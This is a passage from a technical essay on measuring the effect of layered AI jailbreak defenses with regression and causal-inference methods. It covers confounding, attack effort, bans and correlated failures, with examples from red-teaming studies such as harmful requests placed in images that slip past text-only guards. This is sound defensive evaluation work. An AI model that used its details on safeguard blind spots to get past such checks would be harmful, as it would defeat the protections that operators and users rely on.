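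Josephs and Upton's main proposal, hypergraph adjusted plus-minus, adds a row for every smaller group within a lineup, containing the group's total results, and fits individual ratings to all the rows. On ten seasons of NBA data, its player rankings agreed more closely with three of four established ratings than the rankings from ordinary adjusted plus-minus did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, and Josephs and Upton acknowledge that player rankings have no ground truth. For the 2021–22 Philadelphia 76ers, the rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with raw plus-minus, so the order was mostly the same. Two players who always played together would also have identical results in the added rows, so the method would still rate them equally.

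### Why good predictions don't validate the split

A contribution model can predict breach rates very well while dividing credit badly among the layers. The next table gives the predicted breaches per 1,000 attacks for four ways of splitting the joint multiplier of 0.1.

| Multipliers for F and C | FC (tested) | SFC (tested) | F (untested) | SF (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.25 (true) | 50 | 40 | 200 | 160 |
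| 0.316 and 0.316 | 50 | 40 | 158 | 126 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 500 | 400 |

All four splits make the same predictions for every tested configuration, so holding out some of the attempts can't show which split is right. Holding out a whole configuration doesn't help either. If the analyst leaves out SFC and fits the model to the other three configurations, every split correctly predicts 40 breaches, because S multiplies FC's 50 breaches by 0.8. Sill's test on unseen basketball games has the same limitation for teammates who always play together.

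The predictions differ only for configurations that separate the layers, and those are often the ones an operator cares about. An operator thinking of dropping C needs the figure for SF. Dropping C actually adds 120 breaches per 1,000 attacks, but the equal split predicts 86, and the other two splits predict none and 360.

Testing F alone would separate its effect from C's. If 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed against F alone, compared with 500 of 1,000 against the bare model, F's multiplier is 0.4, with a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.46, which excludes the equal split's 0.316. Dividing the pair's combined multiplier of 0.1 by 0.4 then gives 0.25 for C when it runs behind F, though C's multiplier on its own could differ if the two layers tend to catch the same attacks. Even 100 attacks on F alone would narrow the range for its multiplier from 0.1–1 to roughly 0.27–0.60, which is more than any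 number of attempts on the original four configurations could do.

### Remedies without a new test

If the operator can't run F alone, the analyst has to bring in an assumption or give up on the split.

The lasso assumes that few layers matter. Every split of −2.30 into two negative effects has the same lasso penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them. Software that updates one coefficient at a time will usually give the whole effect to whichever column comes first. An analyst could then attribute the whole effect to F or to C, depending on the order of the columns. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* warns that the lasso picks arbitrarily among highly correlated predictors and breaks down when they are identical.

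This can also harm predictions. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated yes-or-no outcomes with seven predictors, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.8. With three events per predictor, the typical error in the predicted probabilities was 0.094 without a penalty, 0.075 with the lasso and 0.065 with ridge. The review suggests that the lasso did worse than ridge at least partly because it selected among the four correlated predictors at random. The elastic net, which mixes the two penalties, restores the equal split for identical columns.

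Tests of each component are a better basis for treating the layers unequally. For example, separate tests, perhaps by the vendors, might suggest multipliers of 0.5 for F and 0.3 for C. Their product is 0.15, but the attack record shows 0.1, so at least one of the estimates is too high. If the analyst trusts both tests equally, both multipliers fall by the same proportion, to 0.41 and 0.24. If the margin of error for C's test is twice as large on the log scale, C receives four-fifths of the correction, and the multipliers become 0.46 and 0.22. The attack record can correct only the product. Estimates of 0.25 for F and 0.6 for C would have fitted it equally well, so the split depends on the tests' accuracy and assumes that they used similar attacks.

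Petridis and Pelechrinis use informed priors of this kind for basketball lineups. Their model, L-RAPM, minimizes the squared prediction errors plus

λ × Σ (lineup rating − prior rating)²,

where the prior rating comes from the players' previous season. From the fifth week of the 2023–24 season onward, they predicted each week's results from all the earlier weeks. L-RAPM did better than raw lineup ratings overall, and its advantage was largest for lineups with little playing time. For lineups with several hundred possessions, raw ratings were almost as good, because the data had largely replaced the prior.

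When two layers are always on together, attack results never replace the prior for the difference between F and C, which counts as much after a million attempts as after ten. A new layer may also have no earlier test on which to base a prior. Petridis and Pelechrinis had this problem with players who had no rating from the previous season, and set each player's offensive and defensive ratings to −1. An analyst with an untested classifier would have to make a similar guess and should say so.

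Pooling helps with rare layers. For example, in a basketball ratings model called Dummy RAPM, Watts and colleagues pooled players who averaged under 10 minutes per appearance, replacing their individual columns with counts of the missing players. Removing the columns without adding the counts raised the typical error in predicted game margins by 0.015 points compared with keeping every player, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

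A home lineup with one such player did 1.59 points worse per 100 possessions than the model otherwise predicted. Watts and colleagues caution that this is not a rating of any individual, since coaches tend to use these players in particular situations. If each minor filter appears in only a few configurations, an analyst of attack records could similarly count how many of them were on. Using the count assumes that the filters are roughly interchangeable. It would not help with F and C, because their count would always be 0 or 2 and would add no information beyond a single column for the pair.

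Reporting the pair as one unit requires the weakest assumption. With 1,000 attacks on each of the four configurations, the analyst can estimate that F and C together multiply breaches by 0.1, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.12. The estimate applies to any deployment that keeps both layers on in their current versions. It doesn't show what would happen if an operator dropped one of them, and dividing the effect between F and C without evidence wouldn't show that either.

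### Checks an analyst can run

An analyst can compute the rank of the configuration table, which is the number of independent columns, before anyone runs an attack. With a column of ones for the base rate, the table for None, S, FC and SFC has four columns but a rank of 3, so one combination of effects is non-identifiable. Software can find that combination, which here is "F minus C". It does not include S, so the estimate for S is unaffected. An analyst who reports only that the table lacks full rank may discard identifiable estimates along with the non-identifiable ones.

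Some shortfalls in rank would remain even if testers tried every configuration. Devlin and Uminsky (2020), in *Identifying group contributions in NBA lineups with spectral analysis*, consider a team of 15 players, which can form 3,003 five-player lineups. Because every lineup has exactly five players, the 15 individual effects, measured from the team's average, have only 14 independent dimensions. The 105 pair effects have only 90 independent dimensions once individual effects are removed. An AI deployment that always runs exactly one of three versions of a classifier has the same structure, so testers can learn from the record only how the versions differ, as with base models.

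The condition number detects layers that are nearly inseparable, but analysts compute it inconsistently. *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (2026) reviewed 120 studies and found no common standard. Some studies reported the ratio of eigenvalues without taking its square root, which would turn the 9.9 in the table above into 99. Others used the unweighted matrix X'X, although in a log-odds model the precision of the estimates depends on X'WX, where W holds a weight for each attempt.

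That weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of a breach. It is 0.25 for an attack on the bare model and 0.038 for one on the full configuration, SFC, so the latter carries about 15% as much weight. A record with equal numbers of attempts on every configuration can therefore be less balanced after weighting. The review recommends a version of the condition number that equals 1 whenever the columns are unrelated after weighting.

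Analysts should compute variance inflation factors without the ridge penalty. Macdonald included the penalty λ when he calculated them for his hockey ratings, and he made it large enough to bring them all below 10. This controls the noise, but it doesn't show whether the data can separate two players. For two identical columns, his formula gives 1/(2 + λ)², which is below 0.25 for any positive λ. The pair would fall well under the threshold of 10, even though the data contain no information about the difference between them.

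Refitting the model with several values of λ is a useful check when layers are sometimes deployed separately. Macdonald notes that one hockey player can rate a goal per hour above another under least squares but half a goal below him at λ = 0.5, the value Macdonald chose for power plays. He looked for a λ at which the ratings had stabilized. But a stable split between layers can be misleading, because layers that are always deployed together get equal coefficients at every value of λ.

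Rescaling a column reveals whether the penalty determined how the effect was split between F and C. If the analyst recodes C from 0 or 1 to 0 or 2 and refits with a light penalty, the predicted breach rates should hardly change. If F's multiplier still moves from 0.32 to 0.63, the split came from the penalty. Watts and colleagues did not standardize their columns for the main fit, and they warn that the ratio between their two penalties, 2.2, therefore does not measure how much more one group of coefficients shrank.

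The shrinkage factor d²/(d² + λ) is helpful to report for each combination of layers. In the Bayesian interpretation of linear ridge regression, it is the fraction of the prior variance that the data removed. For the record with five solo attempts per layer, it is 91% for the joint effect of F and C and 9% for the difference between them.

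## Deployments that differ in more than their layers

An analyst can check the table of configurations to see whether two layers always run together. Confounding is harder to notice. It arises when deployments with a layer differ from those without it in some other way that also affects breaches, so an estimate of the layer's effect can be precise but wrong.

Suppose an operator runs two products on the same base model, and both face a mixture of weak and strong attacks. An output classifier cuts the breach rate by 60% for both kinds, from 10% to 4% for weak attacks and from 60% to 24% for strong ones. The operator installs it only on the riskier product, which draws mostly strong attacks.

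| Product | Classifier | Weak attacks | Breaches from weak | Strong attacks | Breaches from strong | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | off | 900 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 15% |
| Riskier | on | 100 | 4 | 900 | 216 | 22% |

The classifier's true multiplier is 0.4, but the totals give 1.47, which would mean that it makes breaches 47% more common. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 1.77 and would run from 1.44 to 1.49 with a hundred times as many attacks. Collinearity checks don't detect the problem either, because no other layer is switched on and off with the classifier.

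Without the classifier, attackers would have breached the riskier product 55% of the time (10 weak and 540 strong breaches per 1,000 attacks). The error follows from that figure:

apparent multiplier = true multiplier × (55% / 15%) = 0.4 × 3.67 = 1.47.

The factor in brackets compares how often the two sets of attacks would succeed with the layer off, and the estimate is right only when that factor is 1. The analyst can't compute the factor from the totals, because nobody ran the riskier product with the layer off. Testing predictions on held-out attempts doesn't reveal it either, because a model that uses 1.47 predicts new attacks on both products accurately. Hockey statisticians had the same problem with a goalkeeper who looked ordinary until they accounted for the weak teams he played for.

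### How deployments come to differ

| Source of the difference | Causal path |
|---|---|
| Filters chosen to suit the product | classifier on ← product's risk → stronger attacks → breaches |
| Layer and model released together | new classifier ← release → new base model → breaches |
| Attackers who choose their targets | classifier on → some attackers leave → different attacks → breaches |
| Bans | classifier on → flagged accounts → bans → different attackers later → breaches |
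| Unequal attack effort | classifier on ← test plan → number of tries → breaches |

Where attackers move or lose their accounts, the layer changes who attacks. This effect may be valuable, but it differs from the share of attacks that the layer stops. On the other paths, a separate factor determines both whether the layer is on and how hard the attacks are to resist, which is confounding in the strict sense.

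Operators often choose filters to suit the product. Customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service can set the filter's strength for each category of content, separately for prompts and answers, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. Only customers Microsoft has approved may turn the filters off, according to its *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. These customers might be trusted firms with few hostile users, or security firms that send harmful prompts as part of their work, so comparing filtered and unfiltered deployments could either understate or overstate the filters' effect.

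Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* describes how intensive care doctors base treatment on the severity of a patient's illness. If the sickest patients get a drug, it can appear harmful even when it helps them.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but the two Anthropic products also differ in who can use them. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A low rate of misuse among those partners would therefore be weak evidence that the missing safeguards are unnecessary.

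Public misuse reports have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was an attempt at illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The safeguards may partly explain why there was only one, but Fable 5 was generally available for only about nine weeks of that period. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample.

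Fable 5 was also a joint release, since Anthropic launched the new model with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. A hypothetical release might replace a base model breached by 50% of attacks with one breached by 30%, and a classifier with a pass rate of 40% with one at 25%. The overall breach rate would fall from 20% to 7.5%, a multiplier of 0.375. The better classifier accounts for a multiplier of 0.625 and the better model for 0.6. An analyst who leaves the model out of the regression would credit the classifier with the whole reduction. If the analyst adds a column for the model, the two columns are collinear because they change on the same day, so the effects still can't be separated, but the problem is visible.

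Attackers also choose where to attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that threat actors "hop between models", and links an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before. The 2026 edition adds that threat actors may use different models at different stages of one operation. Neither report shows that a particular safeguard made anyone switch, but it would be surprising if none ever did.

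When attacks move between products, they distort comparisons in ways that depend on the measure. Suppose two identical products each face 900 weak and 100 strong attacks, and 500 of the weak ones move to the second product when the first gets the classifier. The protected product then has 40 breaches in 500 attacks (8%), and the unprotected one has 200 in 1,500 (13.3%). Comparing breach rates gives a multiplier of 0.6, and comparing breach counts gives 0.2. Both are wrong, partly because the unprotected product now receives attacks that the classifier drove away, so it no longer represents what would have happened without the classifier.

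Bans change the mix of attackers over time. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These bans cover many kinds of violation, and jailbreaking may account for few of them. But suppose adding the classifier to the ordinary product cuts its breach rate from 15% to 6%. If bans based on the classifier's flags then remove 80 of the 100 strong attacks, the rate next month will be 4.4%. The classifier will seem to have improved, with an apparent multiplier of 0.30 instead of 0.4, although nobody changed it.

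Bans that caught mainly clumsy attackers would instead make the classifier seem to get worse, because the attackers who remained would be more skilled. Some banned groups also come back, such as an influence operation in OpenAI's 2025 report that was probably of Russian origin.

### Unequal attack effort

Testers can control how hard they attack each deployment, but they often fail to keep it equal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

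*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two attacks that were given different numbers of tries. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a model plainly worded harmful requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Repeated tries can raise the success rate so much that an analyst could easily mistake the effect for a weak layer.

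In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (May 2026) measured how much an attack's results depend on its settings. They used PAIR, an automated attack that works in rounds, on 100 harmful requests. For each of two small open-weight models, they tried nine settings, including one, two and three rounds.

| Model | Lowest of nine settings | Highest | Average | Average with one round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
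|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 69% | 39.7% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28% | 75% | 51.6% | 31.3% | 56.7% | 66.7% |

Two more rounds roughly tripled the breach rate on Mistral-7B and doubled it on Qwen3-0.6B, although no layer changed. If testers had tried one round against the bare Mistral model and three rounds against the same model behind a classifier that stops 60% of breaches, they would have recorded breach rates of 20% and about 24%, and might have concluded that the classifier was useless. With 100 requests per setting, each rate could be off by up to about 10 points through chance, which is far less than the range in the table. Larger models behind filters may respond differently to extra rounds, so the effect may not be the same size in commercial products.

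The amount of effort allowed can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks to five responses per request each, the attack that had led by 32 points fell 50 points behind. They also changed how one of the attacks searched, so the limit alone may not explain the reversal.

Equal effort makes a comparison fair, but the size of a layer's effect still depends on the number of tries. Take a classifier that lowers the success rate of each independent try from 10% to 4%. It multiplies the chance of at least one success by 0.40 for one try, 0.51 for ten, and 0.87 for fifty. If a record doesn't have a row for every try, it should therefore at least include the number of tries each result represents. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that analysts often can't correct such comparisons afterward without very detailed logs. The testing software described in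 *AdversariaLLM* (2025) counts queries automatically and separates the effort of finding an attack from that of repeating it.

### Why a ridge penalty doesn't remove the bias

A ridge penalty reduces error from noise, but noise isn't the reason the classifier's estimated multiplier is 1.47. Penalizing the classifier's effect would pull the multiplier toward 1, though even a very large penalty could not move it past 1 to the true value of 0.4.

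To correct the estimate, the analyst needs a control, which is a column for something else that affects breaches, in this case whether each attack was weak or strong. Strong attacks succeed six times as often as weak ones, and a model with this multiplier estimates the classifier's effect correctly. If a penalty shrinks the multiplier, the model only partly corrects for the riskier product's harder attacks and attributes the rest of their effect to the classifier. The next table shows, for several fixed values of the strong-attack multiplier, the classifier multiplier that reproduces each product's total breaches.

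| Multiplier for strong attacks | Estimated multiplier for the classifier |
|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 1 (no adjustment) | 1.47 |

With plenty of data, a modest penalty does little harm. In a simple model of breach counts, shrinking the 6 to a 3 would take a λ of about 24 with 2,000 attempts, but only about 0.5 with 40 attempts. A record spread over dozens of products and attack families can have as few as 40 attempts for each.

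In *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) called this problem regularization-induced confounding. A penalty on the controls grows with the size of their estimated effects. If a treatment and its controls vary together, the model can reduce the penalty and fit the data almost as well by exaggerating the treatment's effect and shrinking the controls' effects.

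DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, give an exact formula for the bias in a linear model whose penalty applies only to the controls. (They also correct a small mistake in an earlier version by Hahn and colleagues.) With one control it reduces to

bias = ρ × b × λ / (r + λ).

In this formula, b is the control's effect on the outcome, and ρ is the difference in the control's average between attempts with the layer and without it. r is the variation in the control that remains after subtracting its average in each of those two groups. If λ is zero, so is the bias. As λ grows, the bias approaches ρ × b, which is the error from leaving the control out. The layer's true effect does not appear in the formula, so even a layer with no effect can seem to have one.

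The bias grows quickly as the groups differ more. In the invented case, strong attacks make up 90% of one group and 10% of the other, so ρ is 0.8 and r is 180. With λ = 20, the bias is 8% of the control's effect. If the shares were 99% and 1%, the bias would be 49%. DiTraglia and Liu note that an analyst who sets λ from the likely size of the controls' effects ignores how closely the controls follow the treatment, although the bias depends on both.

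Hahn and colleagues measured the bias from shrinking controls in simulations with 1,000 observations and 51 possible controls, only one of which was correlated with the treatment. The true effect was 0.1, and shrinkage overstated it by 0.048 on average. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 35% of the time, compared with 96% for least squares, but were less than half as wide, so the less reliable method looked more precise. These figures come from a penalty other than ridge, but Hahn and colleagues report that ridge led to the same basic conclusions. According to *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017), the problem is worst when confounding is strong and the treatment's effect is modest.

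The contribution model proposed earlier avoids part of the problem by leaving the base model and attack family terms unpenalized. But it shrinks the request term, so if testers send their hardest requests mainly to well-defended configurations, the model corrects only partly for the difference in difficulty, and the layers look weaker than they are.

Double machine learning is an alternative when there are too many controls to leave unpenalized. The analyst predicts breaches from the controls, separately predicts from the controls whether the layer was on, and then relates the errors of the first prediction to the errors of the second. Because the layer has its own prediction, shrinking the controls distorts the layer's estimated effect much less. DiTraglia and Liu's Bayesian version estimates everything jointly, and they find it works better than the standard version in small samples. In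 its simple linear form, the method estimates a change in percentage points, which will vary with the setting if layers multiply breach rates by a constant factor. The method also needs some variation in the layer that the controls don't predict. If every risky product has the classifier and no other product does, controlling for product type leaves no variation from which to estimate the classifier's effect.

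### Controls for attack and product

When the controls are accurate, simple comparisons are enough. The ratio of the breach rate with the classifier to the rate without it is 0.4 for both weak and strong attacks. To get a single rate for each deployment, the analyst can apply the four breach rates to a common mix of attacks. With equal numbers of weak and strong attacks, the rate would be 35% without the classifier and 14% with it.

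This adjustment assumes that the record includes everything that differs between the products and affects breaches. It also needs attacks of each kind both with and without the classifier, and the labels must be nearly perfect. The next table shows the estimated multipliers when some labels are wrong at random. The last column again assumes equal numbers of attacks labeled weak and strong.

| Share of attacks with the wrong label | Multiplier among "weak" | Multiplier among "strong" | Combined |
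|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.57 | 0.92 | 1.12 |

With only 5% of labels wrong, the classifier seems useless against weak attacks. Nearly a third of the attacks labeled "weak" on the riskier product are actually strong, and they cause most of that product's breaches in the "weak" group. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* calls the bias that remains after such an adjustment residual confounding.

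The same guide mentions two remedies that suit attack records. The first is a negative control, a comparison in which the layer can't matter. For example, an input filter has no effect on attacks hidden in documents it never receives. If products with and without the filter still differ on these attacks, something else distinguishes the products. The second remedy is to compare two filters with each other instead of comparing one with no filter. Operators who bought either filter probably had similar worries, but this comparison shows only how the filters differ.

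Controlling for some variables makes the estimate worse. Textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warn against holding fixed anything that the treatment itself changes. An earlier layer's verdict is one such variable, though it can be tempting to control for. Suppose 500 weak and 500 strong attacks arrive, and an input filter stops 90% of the weak and 40% of the strong. Without the filter, 350 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. With it, 350 attacks reach the base model and 185 of those succeed. The filter cuts breaches by almost half, but an analyst who looks only at attacks that reached the base model would see a success rate of 53% with the filter and 35% without it, and conclude that the filter makes things worse.

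The same mistake can distort the estimate for a later layer. If the output classifier runs only in deployments that also have the filter, the attacks that reach it are mostly strong, whereas deployments with neither layer receive the full mixture. Comparing the attacks that reach the last stage in these two kinds of deployment would make the classifier look too weak. Pass rates calculated from one configuration's log are still valid. Controlling for whether the base model refused would hide the system prompt's effect, because the prompt works by causing refusals.

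*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting only for variables that were settled before the treatment and influence the treatment or the outcome. The product, the base model and the harmful request usually qualify. An attack's strength qualifies if testers measured it on the bare model, but not if they inferred it from the attack's success against the defenses. The number of tries qualifies if testers fix it in advance, but not in live traffic, where people may try again because a layer blocked them.

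### Replays, rollouts and random assignment

Replaying the same attacks against every configuration removes differences in the attack mix, including differences that nobody measured. In the invented case, replaying the riskier product's 1,000 attacks would give about 550 breaches with the classifier off, compared with 220 with it on, which yields the correct multiplier of 0.4. Everything else has to match, including the base model and the number of tries.

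Replaying saved attacks is also a fair comparison only if the attacks are a fair test of each configuration. Attacks written against a bare model may fail against a classifier because they weren't designed to get past one. A layer can also perform well because its developer trained it on the attacks used to test it. After researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. That result is good evidence that the reported weakness is closed, but much weaker evidence that the classifier blocks other techniques.

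If an operator adds a layer to its products at different times, breach rates in the products still without it reflect the effect of other changes. Suppose the riskier product starts without the classifier and 55% of attacks on it succeed. It gets the classifier in the same month that both products get a better base model, which multiplies breach rates by 0.8. The riskier product's rate falls to 17.6%, which is 0.32 of its old level, while the ordinary product's falls from 15% to 12%, which is 0.8 of its old level. Dividing 0.32 by 0.8 shows that the classifier multiplies the riskier product's breach rate by 0.4.

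This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two breach rates would have changed in the same way without the classifier. The scale matters again. Subtracting percentage points gives an effect of 34.4 points (37.4 minus 3), but the riskier product's rate would have been 44% without the classifier, so the real effect was 26.4 points. Timing matters too, because if operators add a layer right after an unusually bad month, breaches would probably have fallen anyway. The comparison also fails if attackers move from the protected product to the one still waiting for the classifier.

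An analyst may want to control for changes in the attack mix after the rollout, but the classifier may have caused those changes. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) finds that neither usual response is easy to justify. Including such a control requires that the treatment didn't change it, while dropping it requires that it doesn't influence how outcomes would have changed without the treatment. Replaying a fixed set of attacks before and after the rollout avoids the choice.

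Random assignment needs the fewest assumptions. If a coin flip decides which accounts get the classifier, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways the operator can't observe. The operator should assign whole accounts instead of single requests, because otherwise an attacker could resend a request until the classifier was off.

Randomly assigned groups can still become different over time. *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies* describes this happening even in randomized vaccine trials. The people most likely to catch flu get it early, and faster in the unvaccinated group, so the vaccine can seem to wear off when it hasn't. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that studying only those who remain undoes the randomization. Bans could cause the same bias in a trial of the classifier, because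 they would remove more accounts from the group whose requests it flags.

An analyst can therefore measure the share of attacks that the classifier stops by comparing only each account's first attack across groups. To include the effect of bans, the analyst can instead count every breach by all accounts originally assigned to each group, including those later banned.

Few operators would leave some live accounts unprotected for a trial, but they can randomize which layers are active on a test copy of the system. With a factorial design, which uses planned combinations of layers, they can estimate the effects of several layers at once. Such a test measures how well the layers stop the testers' attacks, but it can't measure whether a layer deters real attackers.

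## Layers that fail together or change each other

So far, we have assumed that the input filter (F) and the output classifier (C) in the invented deployment miss attacks independently. Real layers often miss the same attacks. They can also change each other's behavior. For example, a system prompt can alter the answers that an output classifier has to judge. Random assignment solves neither problem. It lets an analyst measure each layer's own effect without bias, but the analyst can still be badly wrong about the combined effect of two layers.

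### The joint pass rate

For each attack, give a layer a score of 1 if it would let the attack through and 0 if it would stop it. The average score is the layer's pass rate p, and the scores have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). An attack gets past two layers only when both score 1, so the joint pass rate is the average of the product of the two scores. That average equals the product of the two pass rates plus the covariance, which is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations:

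joint pass rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The formula is exact as long as both layers face the same attacks. F has a pass rate of 0.4 and C has one of 0.25, so the square root in the formula is 0.212. Independence gives a joint pass rate of 0.10, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.21. At that correlation, 103 of the 500 attacks per 1,000 that the bare model would answer get past both layers, compared with 50 under independence. The joint pass rate can reach at most 0.25, at a correlation of 0.71, because two layers together can't let through more attacks than the stricter one does alone.

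A contribution model that only adds up layer effects has no term for this overlap, so its estimates depend on which configurations the testers tried. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.5, a log link, no penalty and equal numbers of attacks on each configuration.

| Configurations in the record | Multiplier for F | Multiplier for C | Predicted breaches per 1,000 with both on (true figure: 103) |
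|---|---|---|---|
| None, F, C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 50 |
| None, F, FC | 0.40 | 0.52 | 103 |
| None, C, FC | 0.82 | 0.25 | 103 |
| None, F, C, FC | 0.47 | 0.32 | 72 |

Without a test of both layers together, the model predicts half the true number of breaches. It fits the second and third records perfectly, but it attributes the whole overlap to whichever layer never ran alone, so F looks strong in one record and nearly useless in the other. With all four configurations, the model fits a compromise that matches none of them. More attacks would make each of these estimates more precise but would not reduce the disagreement between them.

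Overlap also lowers the removal effects. Switching off F while C stays on adds 22 breaches per 1,000 attacks instead of 75, and switching off C while F stays on adds 97 instead of 150.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

Some attacks are hard for every layer of a certain type to detect. Zhang and colleagues also tested two text-only guards on 100 harmful requests. The guards blocked 100 and 81 of them as text, but neither blocked any when the same words appeared in an image. If half of all attacks used images, the two guards would have pass rates of 50% and about 60%. If their failures were independent, about 30% of attacks would get past both. But every image would get past both and no text would, so the joint pass rate would be 50%. A third guard, which can read images, blocked 99 of the 100 requests in either form.

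The overlap is usually less complete. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied layers that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that the layers should have blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

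To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang works out how many independent layers would miss as much as a given pair does. The formula is

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the pair's two miss rates. An independent pair counts as 2. F and C, with a correlation of 0.5, would count as 1.37. Any two of Yang's judges came to between 1.2 and 1.6, and the rules plus a judge came to between 1.8 and 2.1. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same one, so buying a second judge from another vendor may add little.

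The study did not test attacks adapted to the layers, and its formal test for independence was inconclusive, so Yang claims only that it detected no overlap between rules and judges. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. The rules also did poorly on unfamiliar cases, missing 53% of the harmful actions in a set centered on cloud systems, and a layer with a high miss rate contributes little even if it is independent.

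A change that improves a layer when it is tested alone can add nothing to the full stack. When Yang added rules written for cloud systems, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth. But stacks of three judges plus the rules let through exactly the same actions as before, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

Jailbreak filters show both kinds of result. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested two output guards that reduced breaches by 67.0% and 70.8% on their own. Multiplying their effects predicts a reduction of 90.4%, but together they achieved 83.7%. Two input guards did better than independence. They reduced breaches by 19.2% and 54.0% alone and by 69.6% together, against a prediction of 62.8%. One of these looks for statistically improbable text and the other is a trained classifier, so they probably catch different attacks. (All these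 figures are averages over five attacks and two models, so the predictions would be slightly off even if the guards were independent for each attack.)

Layers seem to work better together when they examine different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a fixed set of jailbreaks, probes of the base model's internal state and the separate classifiers Anthropic had trained appeared to pick up different signals.

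### Three measures of overlap

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers confuse three quantities when they talk about safeguards failing together:

- whether two safeguards, each attacked separately, fail on the same harmful request;
- whether they fail on the same prompt;
- how often an attack on the whole assembled stack succeeds.

The joint pass-rate formula describes only the second of these. The two researchers measured all three with seven safeguards, 100 harmful requests (which they call behaviors) and two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Two safeguards look for statistically unusual text, two are probes at different depths of the base model, and one is a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The other two are a system prompt that encourages refusals and a "majority-vote" defense, which runs several altered copies of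 each prompt and returns an answer typical of the majority. An automated attack adapted to each safeguard in turn. The researchers repeated everything three times with different random seeds.

#### The same request under separate attacks

The researchers ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The fifteen pairs of safeguards that leave out the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The most correlated pair exceeded the baseline average by only 0.026, while the three baseline correlations differed by up to 0.094, so no pair was distinguishable from two runs of the same attack. The experiment therefore gives no reason to blame any particular pairing for the safeguards' shared failures, though it doesn't show that the safeguards are independent.

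Much of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a log-odds model with a random intercept for each request, like the term u in the contribution model. The intercepts had a standard deviation of 2.73. On the log-odds scale, the remaining randomness in each attempt has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so the share of variance due to the request is

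2.73² / (2.73² + 3.29) = 69%.

If difficulty were the only thing the safeguards shared, the fitted model would predict an average correlation of 0.49 for the fifteen pairs. The observed average was 0.59.

The contribution model's request term can account for a good part of the overlap, but only if the analyst averages the predicted breach rates over all requests. A prediction for one typical request treats the layers as independent. The term assumes that a difficult request is difficult for every configuration, so it can't represent a request that gets past F easily but not past C.

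The share due to difficulty varies. It was 50% on Llama-2 and 39% under a second automated attack on Vicuna. Llama-2 refused so often that, even without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests. The baseline correlations on Llama-2 ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 and were too unstable to compare pairs.

#### The same prompt

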